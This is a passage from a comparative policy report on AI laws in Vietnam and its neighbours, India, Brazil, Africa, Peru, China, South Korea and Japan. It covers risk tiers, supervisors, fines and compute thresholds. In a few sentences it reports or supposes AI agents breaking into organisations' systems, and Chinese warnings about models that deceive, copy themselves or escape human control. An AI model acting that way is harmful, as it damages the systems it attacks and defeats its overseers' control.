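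The law therefore affects foreign developers of frontier models mainly through their products. A chatbot for the public would presumably be medium-risk, because people could mistake it for a human or its output for human work. Its provider would have to notify the ministry, make clear that users are dealing with AI, and add machine-readable marks to generated images, audio and video. But foreign providers of medium-risk systems do not need a contact in Vietnam, so the ministry may have nobody local to deal with. A tutor for Vietnamese schools built on the same model could be high-risk under one of the education entries if it drew on uncontrolled data at a large scale.

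The incident rules apply more broadly. The law counts anyone who trains a model as a developer, and developers must act on serious incidents and report them. If an agent built on a frontier model broke into a Vietnamese power company's systems, the company that trained the model could have a duty to notify the Vietnamese government. This is one of the few parts of the law that address capability risks, and it applies only after an incident.

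Article 16 may matter more to foreign developers than any of the safety duties. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on "national artificial intelligence infrastructure". The prime minister is to issue a list of what the requirement covers. The rule could favour open-weight models, which a Vietnamese company can run on its own servers, over models that American companies offer only from their own data centres. Its effect depends largely on the list and on whether foreign companies' facilities in Vietnam can count as national infrastructure.

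### The neighbours' drafts

Malaysia is the closest to following Vietnam. Its science ministry published voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024, and the government opened a National AI Office that December. The digital ministry is drafting an AI governance bill, which is due in parliament in early 2027. The minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had hoped to finish the draft by mid-2026. Until the bill passes, Malaysia has to rely on laws such as the 1998 communications act, which it used against Grok.

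Indonesia has chosen two presidential regulations instead of a statute, one containing a national AI roadmap and the other covering AI ethics. The ethics regulation builds on a non-binding circular that the communications ministry issued in December 2023. This route is quicker because a president can issue a regulation without a vote in parliament. But under Indonesia's law on lawmaking, only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal penalties. Presidential regulations are better suited to directing ministries than to punishing companies, so the ethics rules will need support from other laws.

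Thailand began drafting AI rules earlier than Vietnam. In 2022 it had a draft decree that sorted AI systems by risk, much like the EU's proposal at the time, and it later drafted a separate law to promote AI. In May and June 2025 its Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted the public on principles that merged the two. The agency proposed that sector regulators draw up their own lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, and that foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative in Thailand. Thailand had three prime ministers between August 2023 and September 2025, which may have slowed the work.

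Legislators in the Philippines have introduced many AI bills, but none has become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so those from the previous Congress lapsed in June 2025. Senate Bill 25, which Senator Pia Cayetano filed in 2025, would regulate AI and create a national commission for it. In January 2024 the speaker of the House of Representatives, Martin Romualdez, said that the Philippines would propose a legal framework on AI for ASEAN when it chaired the association in 2026. But the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ministers signed in Manila that year, covers AI as one subject among several.

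### Supervisors who turn guidance into compliance

Guidance can have real effects on banks and insurers without being law because, unlike most other companies, they need a licence and a regulator inspects them regularly.

In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, followed up its 2018 AI principles by examining how a group of banks managed their AI models and publishing the good practices it found. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, with a 12-month transition after the final version is issued. Under the proposal, a bank's board and senior managers would be responsible for AI risk. The bank would keep an inventory of every use of AI and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls on data, fairness,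 testing, human oversight and outside suppliers.

Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no fine, but MAS states that how well an institution follows them may affect its overall assessment of that institution's risk. If our Hanoi bank had a branch in Singapore, an inspector could ask for the AI inventory and find the credit model missing. MAS could then tell the branch to fix the problem, inspect it more often or delay its plans.

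In 2023, after repeated outages of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS raised the bank's additional capital requirement to about S$1.6 billion and barred it from non-essential IT changes for six months. The case was not about AI, but it will have shown every bank in Singapore how heavily MAS can penalise failures in a related area.

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) works in a similar way with fewer resources. With industry associations, it issued a code of ethics for AI in financial technology in December 2023, and in April 2025 it published guidance on AI governance for banks. Binding rules from 2022 already covered how banks run their IT, so an inspector who finds an untested credit model may be able to treat it as a breach of those rules. The OJK also rates the soundness of each bank, and a poor rating brings closer supervision.

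Vietnam's central bank has gone further by putting its requirements into a binding circular. A draft described by Baker McKenzie (2026) made banks fully responsible for AI they bought from others and required them to audit it independently. Rules like these are the most practical way for a Southeast Asian regulator to influence a foreign developer, because a bank that must document its model will demand the documents from its supplier.

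Supervision of this kind covers only licensed institutions, so it misses the illegal lending apps that cause much of the harm to borrowers in Indonesia. Much of it happens in private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a bank changed its model because an inspector complained. These supervisors also do not oversee recruitment software or chatbots in general.

### Did the voluntary guides prepare the ground?

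The content of Vietnam's AI law only weakly supports the idea that the region's statutes grew out of its voluntary guides, although the timing suggests it. Vietnam's science ministry issued voluntary principles 18 months before the law passed, and Malaysia published guidelines before it drafted a bill. Like Vietnam's law, ASEAN's guide has three risk levels, but it bases them on the severity and probability of harm, while the law's medium tier concerns people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. That idea comes from the EU, as do the conformity assessments. Vietnam's list resembles the guide in giving human involvement so much weight, but data protection laws made the same distinction long before.

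Changes of government and crowded legislative agendas explain the delays in Thailand and the Philippines better than the guides do, although the guides could also have delayed legislation by allowing ministers to say that they had already acted. Thailand was drafting binding rules two years before ASEAN's guide existed and still has no statute. Legislators in the Philippines have always had bills to consider. Singapore opposed early legislation on principle and would probably have passed no AI law even without a guide.

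The guides seem to have made little difference to whether or when governments legislate, but they may have helped companies more. A bank that had worked through AI Verify's checklist would already hold records of its data, model versions and pre-deployment reviews, which are much of what Vietnam's technical file requires. Nobody has published evidence that companies in Vietnam prepared this way, and most of the companies known to have used AI Verify are large and could have managed without it.

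Voluntary guidance has clearly mattered in finance, because inspectors read it. No inspector does the same for ASEAN's guide, or for Malaysia's guidelines outside the regulated sectors. Vietnam's ministry will face a similar problem from March 2027, when it has to check notifications and self-assessments from companies in six sectors. Its formal powers are wide, but it will need enough qualified staff to notice when a provider has put its system in the wrong tier.

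## 2024 to 2026: India, Brazil and African governments take different routes

India decided against a general AI law. Brazil's Senate approved one in December 2024, but the lower house has not yet voted on it. Peru has had a short AI law since 2023. The African Union adopted a non-binding AI strategy, and Africa's largest economies still regulate AI mainly through data protection law.

### India relies on the laws it has

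In March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get government permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Its next attempt, the India AI Governance Guidelines, was much milder. The guidelines came out in November 2025, after a government report on AI governance that January (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

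The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), cover infrastructure, training, regulation, risk, accountability and institutions. They recommend against a separate AI law for now. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) describes the approach as "lightweight" and reliant on existing laws. MeitY reasons that much harmful use of AI is already illegal. For example, impersonating someone with a deepfake breaks India's IT and criminal laws, and the data protection act covers companies that train models on personal data without consent.

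India's data protection act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which is a good part of what developers collect from the web. A Philippine or Brazilian regulator can object to training AI models on this data, but an Indian one would have much less legal basis to do so.

The guidelines are based on seven principles, which the government calls sutras, including "innovation over restraint". MeitY took them from a committee on AI in finance that India's central bank had set up. The government think tank NITI Aayog had published an earlier list of seven principles, based on the constitution, in February 2021, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*.

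An AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute are to carry out the guidelines, according to the government's press office, PIB. The group coordinates ministries and regulators, and the committee advises it. The government announced the safety institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres. The government also funds research on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity at the Indian Institutes of Technology, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. None of the three bodies can fine a company or make a developer hand over a model for testing.

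India's binding rules come from its 2023 data protection act, which the government is bringing into force in stages under rules issued in November 2025. The Data Protection Board came first, and most duties on companies start in May 2027. The board investigates breaches and complaints and can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $28 million), but the ministry writes the rules and the government appoints the board's members. Companies the government designates as especially significant must carry out a yearly impact assessment and audit, and check that their algorithms are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This check is the closest the Indian rules come to regulating automated decisions.

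In February 2026 the government also amended its rules for online platforms. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated audio and video, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. India has no AI act, but its deadlines for AI-generated content are some of the strictest anywhere. With only three hours to decide, platforms will probably remove content before checking whether it is unlawful.

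### What the New Delhi summit agreed

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as a meeting on the dangers of frontier models. India was the first country in the Global South to host, and it shifted the emphasis to access, skills and economic development.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. On safety, it calls for industry-led measures and supports the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practices. It contains no commitment to test models for dangerous abilities and no thresholds above which a developer should hold a model back.

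AI companies made separate promises in New Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. These promises are weaker on catastrophic risk than those made at the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for frontier models and not to deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a set threshold. But testing in more languages also matters for security, as Singapore's second red-teaming exercise suggested.

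### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's bill is the most ambitious of these projects. A commission of jurists drafted the base text in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate approved it without a roll call on 10 December 2024, and three senators spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. The details below come from that month's committee version, as set out in the *Complementação de Voto* by the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

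| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Manipulating people into harmful behaviour; predicting who will commit crimes from personality or past conduct; unfair social scoring by the state; autonomous weapons; live facial recognition in public, with exceptions | Ban |
| High risk | Hiring and firing; admission to schools and universities; access to essential services; emergency dispatch; medical diagnosis; self-driving cars; border control | Impact assessment, testing, documentation, measures against bias, human supervision |
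| Other | A shop's chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content |

Exceptions weaken two of the bans. The bill exempts systems used solely for national defence, so its ban on autonomous weapons would presumably not apply to the armed forces. The ban on facial recognition has exceptions for finding fugitives and executing arrest warrants. Police have to scan everyone in a crowd to find a fugitive, and there are always outstanding warrants, so these exceptions could allow scanning at almost any time.

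The high-risk list is wider than Vietnam's and includes recruitment software, which Vietnam leaves out. It would also cover software that sets priorities for public medical assistance, so the emergency ranking tool in the earlier hospital example would probably be high-risk in a Brazilian public hospital. Regulators could add more uses after a public consultation.

Brazil's bill would give companies more freedom over classification than they have in Vietnam, where every provider has to classify its own systems. A preliminary assessment, compulsory in earlier versions, would be optional for most companies, but doing one would count as a "good practice" in their favour if they later face a penalty. Gomes also accepted senators' proposal to remove the algorithms of internet platforms from the high-risk list, on the grounds that the wording was too vague and that the bill must not threaten free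 expression.

In late November 2024, Gomes also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The remaining provisions on jobs mostly direct regulators to write guidelines.

### Rights for the people affected

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill has a separate chapter on individual rights. Everyone would have the right to know when they are dealing with AI and to be protected from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand a free explanation in plain language, contest the result, and ask for a human review.

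The right to human review goes beyond Brazil's data protection law, which guarantees a review but not one by a human. However, the review is to take account of "context, risk and the state of the art", which leaves a loophole. Companies could also do without human supervision if they prove that it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and adopt effective alternatives. Public bodies face firmer rules and must give citizens a human explanation and review of any high-risk decision with significant effects.

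If our online lender operated in Brazil, the refused applicant might get none of the additional rights. The high-risk list mentions access to "essential" private services but does not name credit. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, a law firm's comparison with the EU's Act, interprets the Senate text as excluding credit scoring and expects lobbying on both sides in the lower house. The same software will be high-risk in Europe, but in Brazil the applicant would have to rely on the data protection law.

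Judges would have to shift the burden of proof to the company if the person who suffered damage was in a weak position or if the workings of the AI system made the case too hard to prove.

### How the bill treats general-purpose models

Unlike Vietnam's law, the Brazilian bill sets duties for general-purpose models. Every developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to assess its risks, including possible "systemic risk". If it found systemic risk, it would have to do the following before a commercial release:

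- describe the model and document the tests it ran to identify and manage foreseeable risks
- document the risks it could not remove
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data
- limit the use of energy and other resources
- write instructions that companies building on the model can understand

The duties apply to free and open-source models too. Several senators tried to limit them to high-risk uses, and Gomes rejected their amendments.

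The Brazilian bill's weak point is its definition of systemic risk as harmful effects with a significant impact on individual and social rights. The EU presumes systemic risk above a set amount of training computation, which an outsider can at least estimate, but the Brazilian bill has no such threshold and leaves the first judgement to the developer. Its definition does not mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although a serious attack would certainly affect people's rights. The bill also does not require red teaming or protection of a model's weights. A developer that honestly documented a dangerous ability might comply with this part of the law and could then release the model.

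Companies would also have to report serious incidents, including interruptions to critical infrastructure, by a deadline that regulators have yet to set. The authority could take preventive measures before a case ends if it had good reason to fear damage that would be hard to repair, and it could suspend the development, supply or operation of a system as a sanction. It could also receive anonymous reports, one of the few ways a Brazilian regulator could learn about problems inside a laboratory in California.

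Developers probably worry more about copyright. The bill would make them disclose which protected works they used, let rights holders refuse permission, and require payment for use in training. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) highlights the payment rule, which appeals to news publishers. Foreign authors who live abroad would be paid only if their own country gave Brazilians equivalent rights.

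### Who would enforce it

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system in which regulators for health, telecoms, finance and other sectors apply the law in their own areas. The ANPD would issue general rules, audit high-risk systems and regulate any activity that no other body covers. That would probably include general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one sector. The ANPD has already acted against Meta over training data and X over Grok.

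The maximum fine would be 50 million reais (about $9 million) per infringement or 2 per cent of the group's revenue in Brazil. The EU's maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a developer that earns $20 billion a year worldwide, $400 million of it in Brazil, the EU percentage comes to $1.4 billion and the Brazilian one to $8 million. The power to suspend a system is the only serious threat to a company of that size.

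The ANPD's role also ran into a constitutional problem. In Brazil, only the executive can propose laws that give government bodies new structures and costs, and this bill came from a senator. The government therefore sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 that sets up the regulatory system and names the ANPD as coordinator. *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (Baumert, 2025) treats the two bills together as the core of Brazil's strategy.

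Barbieri Advogados doubts that the ANPD could cope, because it has a small technical staff and was slow to start enforcing the data protection law. The firm estimates that meaningful enforcement might not begin until 2030 or later if AI follows the same course. Given the ANPD's recent cases, this may be too pessimistic.

### Two years without a vote

| Date | Progress of the bill |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Senate approves it |
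| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| 20 May to 30 September 2025 | A special committee of the Chamber holds 12 hearings |
| December 2025 | The committee ends the year without a vote |
| 19 and 27 May 2026 | Planned dates for the rapporteur's report and the vote pass without either |
| 9 June 2026 | The Chamber's president postpones the vote again |
| November 2026 | The bill is still in the Chamber |

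The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had said the committee would vote on the framework before the end of 2025, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported. Civil society groups had complained that they could not see the text, and Transparência Brasil, in its *Open letter*, asked Ribeiro to publish it with enough time for analysis. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then agreed with Ribeiro on the May 2026 timetable. That timetable collapsed because of political deadlock, disputed provisions and the approaching elections, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

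In June, Motta said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate's agreement matters because the bill has to go back there if the deputies change it much. Barbieri Advogados had predicted that a bill not passed by August would slip to 2027. Even if it is delayed, the bill will survive the change of legislature, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that came from the Senate.

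In June 2026 the science and technology committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved a narrower bill on consumer rights for AI users, including transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

Sector regulators have not waited either. Since August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine has barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis or prognosis directly and left the final decision to the doctor. The telecoms regulator has added eight AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, to its binding general rules. TozziniFreire also reports that the ANPD is running a sandbox until December 2026 with three companies, one of which makes security software for AI agents.

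### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Like ASEAN's guide, it does not bind members. It covers 2025 to 2030 and asks governments to write national strategies, apply existing laws, look for gaps in them, and invest in computing power, skills and data in African languages. It treats AI mainly as a means of development in farming, health and education. The dangers it stresses include bias, disinformation, job losses and dependence on foreign technology.

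The AU has a binding treaty on personal data, the Malabo Convention of 2014. Adopted two years before the GDPR became law, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But it needed 15 ratifications and took nine years to get them, entering into force in June 2023 without Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. The AU's voluntary strategy took much less time because, like ASEAN's guide, it did not need ratification.

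### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

| Country | In force | AI policy | Maximum data protection fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data protection act of 2019 | National strategy for 2025 to 2030; AI bill in the Senate | 5 million shillings or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Nigeria | Data protection act of 2023, with a detailed directive of 2025 | National strategy, first published as a draft in August 2024 | 10 million naira or 2 per cent of gross revenue, whichever is greater |
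| South Africa | Data protection act of 2013 | Policy framework of August 2024; draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 | 10 million rand |

Kenya's AI strategy, launched in March 2025, commits the government to work on infrastructure, data and research, and to develop a legal framework. It creates no duties for companies. The data commissioner's July 2026 guidance on AI explains existing law. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2026 would sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and create a separate AI commissioner.

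The present law's "whichever is lower" wording caps the commissioner's fines at 5 million shillings, or less than $40,000, however large the company. The commissioner's orders matter more, but in the Worldcoin case the interior ministry and a court had to enforce them.

Nigeria has the strongest financial penalties of the three. In 2025, its data protection commission issued a directive that explains how the act applies to new technologies, including AI, and requires companies to assess the risks before using them. After a joint investigation with the commission, the competition authority fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. Meta warned in 2025 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. The case did not involve AI models, but it shows that an African regulator can impose a large fine on a global technology company, and that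 the company may threaten to withdraw its services in response.

South Africa's government published a policy framework in August 2024 and a full draft policy for comment in April 2026. The draft proposed several new bodies, including an AI regulator. The government withdrew it within weeks, after journalists found that its reference list included nonexistent academic works, apparently invented by an AI tool. Until a new draft appears, South Africans can rely mainly on the Information Regulator and the right to make representations about automated decisions.

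Data protection authorities, alongside competition and financial regulators, are responsible for nearly all the binding regulation of AI in these countries. They can act on behalf of someone who has been refused a loan, but none has a mandate to test frontier models, and none of the national strategies would give them one.

### Peru has a statute

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023, the first AI law in Latin America. It is a few pages long, promotes the use of AI for development and lists principles such as risk-based security standards. The duties came in a September 2025 regulation, which bans certain uses and requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones, using risk tiers that follow the EU's.

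The digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office supervises Peru's law. It must refer most violations to other authorities, such as the consumer protection agency and the data protection authority, which can punish them only under their own laws. Most private companies have one to four years to comply, depending on their sector. Someone wronged by an AI system today therefore has a better chance of redress with Brazil's ANPD, even though Brazil has no AI law.

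### Are these countries rule-takers?

Critics complain that Europe writes the AI laws, the United States and China build the models, and governments elsewhere adapt to both.

Kenya and Nigeria have automated decision clauses in force that are modelled on the GDPR. Brazil's legislators used the EU's AI Act as a primary reference for their AI bill, and the law firm Barbieri Advogados traces several provisions to it. The firm advises companies to comply with the European law first and then adjust for Brazil, which would make Europe's choices the default in Brazil whatever Congress decides. The bill would also require regulators to encourage internationally recognised standards and certificates, and Brazil is only one of many participants in the bodies that write them.

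Governments also adopt the borrowed rules without the institutions that made them work. The EU's data protection authorities had decades of experience when it introduced the AI Act, whereas Kenya still had to appoint a commissioner after its data protection act took effect.

Foreign pressure comes from the United States as well as Europe. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covers its treatment of American digital companies. A rule requiring those companies to pay Brazilian authors would be an easy target.

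The strongest evidence against the complaint is in the texts themselves. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed an earlier AI bill in 2021, when the EU's Act was only a proposal. Brazil's rights chapter and its payments to authors have no counterpart in that Act, and the payments owe much to a campaign by Brazilian musicians. Lobbying by Brazilian industry explains the missing worker protections better than EU influence does. South Africa wrote its automated decision clause before the GDPR, though it borrowed from an older European directive. India considered the European model, decided against it, and took its principles from its own central bank.

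Borrowing foreign rules can help a country. Meta gave Brazilians better notices partly because it had already built them for Europeans. If a small country invents its own requirements, foreign companies may ignore them or leave.

The complaint is more convincing about power than about texts. Even if Brazil wrote an entirely original chapter on general-purpose models, it would still depend on foreign developers to run the tests and report the results. Despite having 1.4 billion people and hosting the summit in its capital, India obtained promises on usage data and languages but none on limiting the models' capabilities. It had chosen to ask mainly for access, which other developing countries also wanted, but asking for access first leaves a government less room to insist on conditions.

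## 2023 to 2026: China, South Korea and Japan write rules for large models

China, South Korea and Japan are in a stronger position than governments that depend entirely on foreign developers, because domestic companies build large models. China's regulators can summon the managers of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, whose models compete with the best American ones. South Korean and Japanese developers are some way behind, but both countries are large markets for AI products. China requires companies to file public chatbots with the state before launch, South Korea imposes safety duties on models above a computing threshold, and Japan has an AI law without fines.

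### China's filing system

On 10 July 2023, seven Chinese government departments led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures took effect on 15 August, according to Conventus Law. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

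China requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the IAPP's translation. The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers nearly every public chatbot. China calls this a filing, but companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

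By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only has to register with its local internet office, and 955 apps had been registered this way. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

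Providers that build on another company's model must choose one that has completed the filing. Because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, this rule mostly steers Chinese companies towards Chinese models.

### What a provider must prove

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

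The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer. The limit on refusals discourages developers from making a chatbot safe by having it avoid every political subject.

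These are numerical pass marks, which Singapore's AI Verify never set. China could set them because it was mainly testing for content its government had already decided to forbid. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* likewise describes the 2023 measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of content.

In the document's introduction, TC260 tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software or biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A national standard on the same subject replaced the document in November 2025.

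### How personal data enters the filing

Article 1 of the 2023 measures lists China's Personal Information Protection Law among their legal bases, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC is also the lead authority for that law, so it handles both privacy and the filing of chatbots.

The assessment covers personal data in three places. To use personal data for training, the provider needs people's consent or another legal basis, and separate consent for sensitive data. China's law has no general legitimate-interest basis, but it allows reasonable use of information that is already public. Users must also be able to stop the provider from training on their prompts. TC260 suggests that opting out take no more than four clicks from the main screen, whereas Meta's original opt-out in Brazil took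 eight steps. The 31 risks include privacy violations, so the test questions must check whether the model reveals personal details.

Our online lender would have to file a public chatbot, or register it if it used a model that had already been filed. Its loan-scoring software would need neither, because it generates nothing for the public. An applicant refused a loan in China would have to rely on the data protection law, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them and reject such a decision if software made it alone.

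A provider that breaks the 2023 measures faces penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the regulator can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. It can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### Labels, and a plan for a law

Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a label that users can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and a metadata record that identifies the provider. Social networks must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers when content is AI-generated or probably is. The rules also forbid removing the metadata.

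China still had no general AI statute as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The national legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision but contains no detailed duties for companies.

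On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for AI from development to use. Developers would be expected to disclose safety risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. The agency also promised transition periods, regulatory sandboxes and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Wang gave no date for a draft of the law. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the announcement.

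iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) connects the announcement to recent incidents in which American models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It also reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in September to hold talks on AI risks and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Chinese officials have become more worried about loss of control. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that models are beginning to improve themselves and asks whether the speed and direction of this process could escape human control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The framework is guidance, however, and the filing rules still focus on what chatbots say to the public.

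### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, broader management duties for high-impact AI, and safety duties for frontier models.

High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. It includes uses in energy, healthcare, hiring and loan screening that could significantly affect people's lives or rights. Operators need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene and records of their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product, which is a weaker duty than a compulsory assessment.

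The frontier track covers "high-performance" AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system must meet a computing threshold, use cutting-edge technology, and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. The threshold is 10^26 operations of cumulative training computation, ten times the EU's.

An operator whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that also set deadlines for reports. The operator does its own testing, and the act does not require it to wait for the ministry's approval before release.

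South Korean officials called these duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). This claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law on frontier developers took effect three weeks before the Korean act.

### What 10^26 operations means

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip from 2023 achieves in practice. Together the chips complete 10^19 operations a second, so they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under 12 days and South Korea's threshold of 10^26 in about 116 days. With 100,000 chips, the developer would reach the Korean threshold in 29 days.

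The threshold is a total number of operations. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second, but reaching that speed would take 250 billion such chips.

Whether a model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations also depends on more than its size. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) used for each token, times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model that used all of its one trillion parameters for each token would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters that used 100 billion at a time and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need only 2.4 × 10^25 operations, under a quarter of the threshold.

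When the act took effect, the ministry held that no model, Korean or foreign, met the test. Outside estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, Grok 4 must have failed at least one of the other two conditions. Developers rarely publish exact figures, and newer models may have qualified since, so it is uncertain whether the ministry's answer still holds.

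ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, calls the computing-power threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and wants the government to judge how systems perform. The criticism has some merit, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. Performance tests would have their own problems, because somebody has to choose them and developers can train for them. Before training begins, developers at least know how much computing power they will use, and South Korea's two extra conditions make the rule less likely to cover harmless systems. Those conditions also give developers two more ways to argue that the duties do not apply to their models.

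### Small fines and a year's grace

The act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local agent, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects the frontier safety duties can be fined only if the ministry investigates and issues an order, and the company disobeys it.

The 116-day training run in the example would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour, nearly 7,000 times the maximum fine. A developer would worry far more about an order to suspend a service than about the fine.

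The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious rights violations. The first fines are therefore unlikely before 2027.

The duty to appoint a local agent may be one of the more useful parts of the law. Under the draft decree described in Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, a foreign company without a Korean office would need an agent if it had total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) or a million daily users in Korea. A chatbot that costs 30,000 won a month would earn 10 billion won a year from fewer than 28,000 subscribers. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative only after the privacy commission began asking about its app. Under this rule, the ministry would have a contact from the start.

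### Japan relies on cooperation

In early 2024 the Japanese government seemed to favour strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that parliament approved on 28 May 2025 took a different course and has no chapter on penalties. Its four chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters, according to the official translation in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

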